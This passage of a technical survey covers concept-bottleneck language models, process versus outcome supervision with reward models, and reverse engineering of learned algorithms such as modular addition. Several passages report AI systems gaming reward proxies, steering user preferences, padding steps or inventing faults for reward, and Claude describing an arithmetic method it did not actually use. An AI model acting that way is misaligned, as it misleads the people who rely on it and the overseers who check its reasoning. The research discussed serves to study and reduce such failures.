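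The main training loss still rewards correct guesses of the hidden tokens. A concept loss compares the activations with the labels from Atlas, which show that a passage contains a concept but not which token expresses it. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − k) over the passage's hidden tokens, where k is a token's activation for that concept. Two tokens with activations of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A third loss trains the unknown concepts to represent the part of h that the labelled concepts miss, and a fourth discourages them from duplicating the labelled concepts.

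Early in training, the sum uses the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones, which borrows from Koh and colleagues' independent scheme. The model then gradually switches to its own predictions. Training also deletes the remainder at random to discourage the model from relying on it. The team tried removing the remainder entirely, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

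### An exact sum, worked by hand

The final step is linear. Each token y in the vocabulary has a vector W_y, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the rewritten h: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The score therefore splits in the same way as h does:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

A hypothetical model with two-entry vectors completes the sentence "The striker's scan showed a case of ...". The vector for "arthritis" is (2, 1) and the vector for "sprain" is (1, −1).

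| Part of h | Activation | Vector | Adds to "arthritis" | Adds to "sprain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint disease (named) | 0.9 | (2, 1) | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Football (named) | 0.5 | (1, −4) | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Remainder | – | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | – | (2.6, −0.5) | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The first entry for "arthritis" is 0.9 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 4.5, and the others follow in the same way. If these were the only two possible words, scores of 4.7 and 3.1 would give "arthritis" a probability of about 83%.

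Setting the activation of joint disease to 0 suppresses it, and the table is enough to predict the result without running the model again. The score for "arthritis" falls by 4.5 to 0.2, the score for "sprain" falls by 0.9 to 2.2, and the probability of "arthritis" drops to about 12%. Direct calculation gives the same scores, since h without joint disease is (0.8, −1.4), and its dot products with the two word vectors are 0.2 and 2.2.

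The prediction holds only if the remainder stays at (0.1, 0.2) during the edit. If the model recomputed it as h minus the concepts, the remainder would grow by exactly what the edit had removed, and both scores would return to their old values. Because the remainder makes up any difference between h and the concepts, the sum would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder could contribute most of each score, in which case the sum would be correct but explain almost nothing.

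Suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B itself is more complicated. Setting football to 0 in the table would raise "arthritis" from 4.7 to 5.7, because football had been lowering its score. In the real model, simply subtracting a concept about publishing promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". The team therefore lowers only the scores that a concept would raise. They also push h away from the concept in earlier layers. The simple sum cannot predict the effect of this push, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

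Pushing the model towards a concept, which the team calls steering, worked less well than the design might suggest. The team tested a late version from the main training run on 72 randomly chosen concepts, with a language model scoring each text from 0 to 2. Steering brought out the concept somewhat more strongly than naming and describing it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was far worse (0.97 against 1.59). Less common concepts did worst, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The team attributed the weak results to the absence of steering in training. After further training with steering, the concept score rose to 1.25 and the writing score to 1.06, which brought the combined score about level with the earlier one for prompting.

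### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes a particular kind of explanation meet five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output, unlike a probe's reading.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how an intervention will change the output. For edits inside the concept module the tolerance can be zero, as in the example above.
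- Validity: training covered the kind of intervention in question. Replacing an input word with the mask token that hides words in training is valid for Steerling-8B. Pushing on its early layers was not valid until the extra training.
- Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate. A variable named "sports" that also carried information about gender would fail.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest as a remainder.

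Nativeness and agreement follow from the architecture, and validity follows from the choice of training data and objective. Interpretation is harder to ensure. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a loss that trains a variable to predict its concept does not prevent leakage, in which the variable also carries other information.

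For coverage, Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, named and unknown together, supply on average 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a score. In the worked example, the same measure for "arthritis" would be 4.3 out of 4.7, or 91%, but the named concepts alone supply only 74%. Someone who wants an explanation in words needs the share from named concepts alone, and for Steerling-8B the 87.6% is only an upper limit on that share.

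Madsen and colleagues say that meeting the conditions does not make the whole model understandable. The guarantee covers particular questions about the output and does not extend to every neuron or attention head (the parts that move information between positions in the text). In the invented example, the table shows that joint disease added 4.5 to the score of "arthritis". It doesn't show how the earlier layers, which contain most of the network's computation, produced an activation of 0.9. The concept module specifies many more variables than a program imposed by IIT, but hardly any of the steps between them.

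### Choosing among equally accurate models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a general reason to hope that a network required to use human concepts can be good enough to deploy. Training data are finite, so many different models may fit them almost equally well. Rudin calls the models within some margin of the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. Developers should then look for that model instead of trying to explain whichever one training happens to produce.

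Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. But COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and experts designed it without machine learning, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether simple models can match neural networks. Rudin's more relevant example is a set of image classifiers that compare parts of a bird with learned examples and are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, and accepts that finding the understandable model can take a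 lot of computation and expertise.

Rudin also argues that explanations made afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads people the other 10%. Even one that matches every output may rely on different factors, as when journalists approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, which COMPAS itself may not use. These are good objections to fitting a second model to the outputs of the first, but they are weaker against discovered algorithms in general, because a description can leave out detail without being false. The pointer program from the digit task cannot recognize handwritten digits, so it could not replace the network, but it could describe exactly how the network uses the digits after recognizing them.

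Madsen and colleagues object to discovery on different grounds. Many networks can be equally accurate, and an explanation found after training depends on which one the training run happened to produce. With a concept module, every run shares the same list of concepts and the same form of sum. This makes runs easier to compare, but two runs could still represent the concept of football with different vectors and give it different weights in the same answer. If two networks do work differently, different explanations of them can both be correct, and a developer about to release one needs the explanation of that one.

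Rudin's argument is more persuasive as a reason to try building understandable models in the first place. Guide Labs' results give it some support, because the concept module appears to reduce performance by a modest amount that does not grow with scale. But a judge can read all of Rudin's three-rule model, while only the last step of Steerling-8B can be inspected that way. No one yet knows whether any language model of similar ability could be readable throughout.

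## Rewarding the steps of reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is written in ordinary language and lets people read much more than the last step. In process supervision, each written step is assessed by people or by a model trained on their judgements, and developers then favour solutions whose steps are judged sound. They hope to produce a system that reaches its answers only by steps a person could check, which would make it easier to understand and safer to rely on.

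### The argument for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising the steps of reasoning in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, an essay from the research organisation Ought (2022). They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers divide a task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning directly. At the other, they optimise the whole system for its final results. Engineers trusted process when they built the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, although they had no record of results from similar telescopes. MuZero, a program that learned Go and chess without human games, is an example of optimising for results. One of its networks looks like a model of the game, but training adjusts all of its networks together to choose winning moves, so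 that network need not represent the game in a way people can read.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to reward the process of reasoning rather than its outcomes. First, many important tasks provide no outcomes to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast of a policy's effects, but people can judge the short steps that go into the forecast, if someone can divide the task into such steps. Second, training on outcomes invites gaming. Developers cannot write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward a proxy, such as a high rating. A proxy does not fully separate things that are good from things that only seem good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising the proxy. If the easiest way to raise it is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect a system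 will eventually do so. If people instead accept each component because they have good reason to think it will do its job, there is no outcome measure to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this safety by construction.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example of gaming in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. If training rewards an assistant for its users' total satisfaction, the assistant can gain by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences does not alter the reward for the action that caused it. Training then gives the assistant no incentive to change users' preferences, though it might still do so.

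This argument is strong against gaming that works through later consequences. It is weaker against a step that merely looks good to the person rating it, because a rating of a step is also a proxy. Stuhlmüller and Byun accept that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system on any single measure, and that it would gradually destroy the separate meanings of the components. They suggest protecting a process-based system by rejecting changes that blur those meanings. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's essay asked why the people running such a system would keep that rule when they were under strong pressure to improve results. Another commenter replied that those people would also worry about how an opaque system behaves in unfamiliar conditions. That worry does give them a reason to keep the rule, though probably a weaker incentive than a visible gain in performance.

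### How a process reward model works

People cannot read every solution a model writes during training, so researchers train a second model to predict their judgements. This second model is a process reward model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a language model write solutions to mathematics problems with one step on each line. People then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. In the simplest version, with only two labels, training the reward model minimises

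$$-\big[y_t\log r_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\big]$$

for each labelled step t. Here y_t is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not, and r_t is the probability of correctness that the reward model gives after reading the problem and the steps so far. An outcome reward model learns in a similar way, but its only label says whether the final answer was right.

To compare whole solutions, researchers combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Taking the lowest score worked almost as well. Many later systems average the scores, and *FunPRM* (2026), which applies process rewards to code, describes this as the typical choice. Emadi (2026) shows in *The Critical Horizon* that adding or averaging can make a solution look reliable when it probably contains an error. If each of 100 steps is correct with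 a probability of 99%, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the probability that all of them are correct is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The score has two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward for updating the model's weights. Uesato and colleagues used a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model generated 96 versions of the next step, the reward model chose one, and the process repeated until the solution was complete. They then trained the model to imitate these solutions.

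Step labels also make learning easier. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so it is hard to tell from a wrong final answer where the reasoning failed. Emadi models this as information lost at each step. If each later step preserves at most 85% of the information about an earlier one, at most 20% is left after ten steps and 4% after twenty. Under these assumptions, the number of examples needed to judge an early step from final answers alone grows exponentially with the number of steps after it.

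### A wrong step and a right answer

Suppose a model is asked for the cost of fencing a square flower bed with an area of 16 square metres, at £3 a metre, and writes the four steps below. The last column shows an automated substitute for human labels. A program has a language model continue the solution eight times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The counts are invented.

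| Step | Label from the final answer | Human label | Continuations reaching £48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The area is 16, so each side is 4 metres. | Correct | Correct | 7 of 8 |
| 2. The fence runs along all four sides. | Correct | Correct | 8 of 8 |
| 3. The length of the fence equals the area, so it is 16 metres. | Correct | Wrong | 8 of 8 |
| 4. 16 × £3 = £48. | Correct | None | 8 of 8 |

The third step is wrong, but the answer is right because a square with sides of 4 metres has the same number for its area and its perimeter. With an area of 25 square metres, the same rule would give 25 metres of fence instead of 20. Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, so training makes the false rule more likely to appear again. Human process supervision rewards the first two steps and penalises the third. The automatic labels reward the third step as well, because continuing from 16 leads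 to the right answer.

How the step scores are combined also affects which solution ranks higher. If a process reward model gives the four steps 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, their product is 0.08, their minimum is 0.10 and their average is 0.73. A second solution might be correct throughout but written in an unusual way, so that each of its four steps scores 0.70. Its product is 0.24, and its minimum and average are both 0.70. The correct solution therefore ranks above the flawed one by product or minimum, but below it by average.

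### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion weights. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, how often people found at least one wrong step. In one such solution, the model correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks, but wrote in one step that "there are 2 days in a day".

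| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers (%) | Flawed reasoning behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Rewards for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

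Imitating human solutions counts as process supervision here, because it trains every step. It barely improved the final answers but made the reasoning considerably sounder. The figures for reasoning are noisy. The 19.8%, for instance, falls to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if only one did.

The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model. Its judgements of single steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other domains, a bad step, such as manipulating a user, may help a system get a good rating.

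Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder competition problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, since these revealed its mistakes. The final reward model, built on GPT-4, chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. On recent examination questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the vote.

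The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison between them was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large process reward model to label identical sets of solutions for training smaller reward models, and process supervision again did better at every dataset size. They argued that the earlier study had found little difference in final answers because it used few step labels. They also said process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method is also the more capable one. The experiment supports the claim about capability, at least for choosing among answers to mathematics problems, but it did not test safety.

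### Process rewards in 2025 and 2026

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), compares labels from sampled continuations, labels from another language model and the human labels of PRM800K. The team tested whether reward models trained on each could find the first wrong step in a solution, using a score out of 100 that combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. The model trained on continuations scored 40.1, the one trained on the language model's judgements 46.5 and the one trained on human labels 56.5, although the human dataset was less than a third the size of either of the others. When the reward models chose among eight answers, the order was reversed, but they differed by only a point and none beat a majority vote.

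Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to answers that are right but rest on flawed reasoning, like the one about the fence. A reward model that overlooks the flaws still gets credit for picking the right answer. They also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, a sign that these models had reverted towards judging outcomes. Some later work scores steps by outcome deliberately. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be right given everything written so far. That probability can help guide a search, but it is a forecast of the outcome. Ought's argument about gaming does not apply to it, because a misleading step earns a high score if it leads to the result the developers measure.

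Researchers continued to use process reward models to choose among answers. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports an October 2026 test on questions about images, in which average accuracy was 54.3% for a majority vote among 16 answers, 55.0% for a standard process reward model and 56.5% for a new design. Researchers also extended the method from mathematics to agents, which act over many steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) lists work on web navigation and software engineering and extends the method to data analysis.

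By then, developers of reasoning models had mostly turned to rewarding final answers in reinforcement learning, but process rewards remained in use. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used a process reward model to filter the solutions that a model learned from. A language model acting as judge then found flawed reasoning in 6% of the trained model's correct answers, compared with 8% under outcome rewards alone. Rewarding steps directly can backfire. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, cite work showing that adding up step scores encourages models to game them, and warn that models may fill solutions with long but empty steps.

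Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found something similar in a model with half a billion weights. They rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, and penalised excessive length. It answered 63.7% of school word problems correctly, against 53.8% for a model rewarded only for final answers. But on a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, against 40% for the other model, and its solutions strayed further from the reference length. Mixing one part outcome reward with nine parts process reward raised the well-formed share to 60%, while accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.1%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that rewarding correct steps need not produce a coherent argument.

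Another approach grades the whole written argument, so it can reward proofs, which have no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, released in November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real. They then used the verifier to reward a model that writes proofs, and also rewarded that model for assessing its own proofs accurately. With extensive search, the proof-writing model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

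### What the reward constrains

A process reward model that only chooses among finished solutions imposes nothing on the model that generated them. Lightman and colleagues used theirs this way in their experiment, deliberately leaving out reinforcement learning on the generator. They argue that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, but this applies only when the scores are used to train the generator.

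Even then, training imposes a standard only on the written text, because a process reward, unlike the loss in interchange intervention training, depends only on the words. A model might recall the answer £48 from a similar problem and then write four correct steps leading to it, and each step would earn full marks. The model can also still read the question as it writes, so the question can influence the answer directly rather than through the steps.

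In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) use the term textual reward aliasing for the general problem that different internal processes can produce the same text and so receive the same reward. They prove a narrow version for attention, which moves information between positions in a text. Suppose three positions hold the values 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 2, and so do weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Everything the network computes from that sum is identical, so no reward for the text can favour one set of weights over the other. The example shows that identical text does not guarantee identical computation, even within a single operation, though few people would call so small a difference a different line of reasoning.

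Any conclusion about the activations therefore also depends on assuming that the model produces each step by the reasoning the step describes, and relies on the earlier steps to reach its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution against this assumption because most of the reasoning happens inside the network's activations, and the written version need not represent it, especially where a model might have an incentive to deceive. Stuhlmüller and Byun did not make the assumption either. They noted that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, since training sets its weights to whatever makes the whole network work well. They proposed limiting the amount of opaque computation between readable steps, and saw Ought's work as complementary to interpretability research. A long chain of thought from one large network can still involve a lot of opaque computation between steps, even if every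 line is readable.

Han and colleagues tried to reward the internal process directly. They trained a small reward model to score activations and attention patterns, and used that score as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 2.88 percentage points on average. But the reward model had learned mainly by ranking solutions with right answers above those with wrong ones, so it rewards internal patterns that tend to accompany success, not a computation that someone specified.

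## Working out the algorithm a network has learned

Every method described so far starts from something people wrote down, whether a program, a list of concepts or a standard for good reasoning, while discovery starts from the trained network. Supporters of discovery expect networks to use algorithms that nobody would have thought to specify. If so, people can learn what those algorithms are only by studying the networks.

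Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the case for working out the algorithms that language models learn. The researchers were often surprised by what they found inside the model. In one study they set out to show that it does not plan its rhymes in advance, and found that it does.

Sharkey and colleagues add that people and networks are good at different things, which suggests that they work differently. A language model one hundredth the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token of a text better than people can. Image classifiers tend to recognise an elephant by the texture of its hide more than by its shape. Some networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do. The protein example is the most persuasive, because people have no method of their own to impose. But networks also use unfamiliar methods for addition, a task for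 which people know a simple method.

### Decomposition, description and validation

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do and how they interact, and test the description. If the description fails a test, they revise it or divide the network differently. The result is often a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one task. *Zoom In* (2020), the first in a series of articles on circuits, stated the founding claim of this work, that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons.

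Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of studying them one at a time. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three concepts and gives each concept a direction in the space of their activations: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation then changes with all three concepts and the second's with two of them, so neither neuron has a single meaning.

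A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. It rewrites the activations h as a longer list of features f, and then rebuilds h from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so training favours solutions in which only a few are active at once. In the example, three features with the directions of A, B and C would be enough. If h is (−0.5, 0.87), its dot products with the three directions are about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU leaves only B active. This training doesn't ensure that a feature has a meaning people can recognise, so researchers still have to describe each one by looking at what activates it and what it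 changes later in the network.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied all three steps to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They studied how it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". For the decomposition, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and used its 30 million features in place of the model's neurons. They then read the texts that activated each feature, grouped features with related meanings, and traced which groups increased the activity of others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed the Texas features also contributed.

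To check the description, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention on a variable that holds the U.S. state, except that the researchers had not decided beforehand that such a variable should exist.

### Adding numbers by rotation

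The best-known complete example of reverse engineering concerns a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. Given two numbers a and b, it had to produce the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but it began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

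A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then adds the two angles using the trigonometric identities

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

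$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

An angle that passes a full turn comes back to where the remainder would be, so the network never has to check whether the total is too large. Finally, it gives every candidate answer c the score

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\Big)$$

where p is 113 and the weights α_k say how much each frequency counts. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so every term in the sum reaches its peak at the correct c.

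The same method works for 8 + 7 modulo 12, where the answer is 3. With k = 1, each number is worth 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which together mean an angle of 90 degrees. That is the angle for 3. With k = 5, each number is worth 150 degrees, and the calculation goes the same way. If both frequencies have a weight of 1, the candidates score as follows:

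| Candidate c | Score from k = 1 | Score from k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With either frequency alone, the right answer scores highest, but by only 0.13. With both, it leads by 1, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. With 113 numbers on the circle, the lead at a single frequency would be only about 0.0015, and the network used five frequencies.

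### The evidence for this algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by noticing waves in the vectors that the network had learned for the 113 numbers. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to these vectors. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

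Next they looked at the weights that turn the last layer of neurons into scores. Ten directions account for almost all of this step, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the neurons' activity closely follows the cosine or sine of the summed angle. The score formula, with only five fitted weights, explains 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores. The individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the activity.

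Like a successful probe, these results show only that the waves are present, so the researchers also intervened on the network. When they replaced the activity of all 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

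This evidence is unusually good because it covers each stage from input to output, and the interventions show that the network needs the described parts and little else. The explanation also let the researchers track the algorithm as it formed during training, which they could not have done from the network's answers alone. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The algorithm developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance then improved suddenly as training removed the remaining memorised answers.

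Similar methods appear in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found wave-like features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images of the answer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proved that idealised networks built from such waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as their hidden layer grows without limit.

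How researchers break down a network can determine whether they find its algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that networks that learn modular multiplication use only a few frequencies when analysed with the version of the Fourier transform that suits multiplication. Researchers had used the version that suits addition, which made the networks seem to use every frequency at once and suggested a messier method. The networks actually multiply by adding exponents. For example, 3³ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, and 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4, so 6 times 4 modulo 7 can be found by adding the exponents 3 and 4 to get 7. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps modulo 7, so 3⁷ leaves the same remainder as 3¹, which is 3. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3.

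### The clock and the pizza

A small change to a network can lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method described above, which the paper calls the clock. Another network was the same except that its attention was constant, so it always gave the input positions equal weight. Both learned to answer perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but the second used a method that nobody had described before.

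The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and attention makes this possible. Without attention, the network averages the two points. For 8 + 7 modulo 12, the points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.5), and their average is (−0.68, −0.68), at an angle of 225 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90, the angle for 3. The pair 11 and 4 has the same sum and averages to (0.18, 0.18), which is on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Doubling its angle of 45 degrees also gives 90. The averages of all pairs with the same answer lie on one such line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

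To double an angle, the network needs little more than absolute values, which its neurons can compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score at one frequency is

$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The first factor is the distance of the averaged point from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor is zero when the two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 12, this happens for both 8 + 2 and 7 + 1, so the network could not tell the answers 10 and 8 apart using this circle alone. It compensates by using several circles.

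*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the clock as adding angles and the pizza as adding vectors. Zhong and colleagues tested predictions that follow from this difference. In the pizza, the score for the right answer should depend on the difference between the inputs, and in the network with constant attention it did. The two inputs should also affect the scores in the same way, because the pizza only adds them. A measure of this symmetry was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the standard transformer. When the researchers kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

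Even the wrong formula fitted fairly well, so a good fit is weak evidence by itself. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same with artificial data, where each of the two formulas explained 81% of the variation in scores generated by the other. Nanda and colleagues reported 95%, which is well above this, but the clearest way to distinguish the two algorithms is a test on which they make different predictions.

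Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and normal attention in varying proportions. As the share of normal attention rose, the networks switched sharply from the pizza to the clock, with wider networks switching at a larger share. Some networks near the boundary may use both methods at once. Many others used different methods. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. The researchers left the remaining methods for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since looked for a single, more abstract algorithm behind the variants.

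This result supports the case for discovery, since few people would have thought of the pizza algorithm. It also means that discovery takes more work, because a correct explanation of one network may be wrong for another with the same task and nearly the same design.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps, although Anthropic did not design it to calculate. When Lindsey and colleagues traced its features on 36 + 59, they found that it used neither a huge memorised table of sums nor the method taught in schools.

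Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Like many people, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits, but it does not carry a 1 to the tens.

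The researchers also asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. When the researchers traced the features behind the "95" in this conversation, they found the same set as before. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own method for doing it internally. Process supervision would have rewarded every step of Claude's explanation because each step is correct, even though Claude did not perform the calculation it described.

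The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic, such as a list of academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so its volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature was active where Claude had to predict the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, whose sum ends in 8, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone writing an addition program for Claude would probably not have thought to connect it to references. How Claude recognises that such a text calls for addition remains unexplained.

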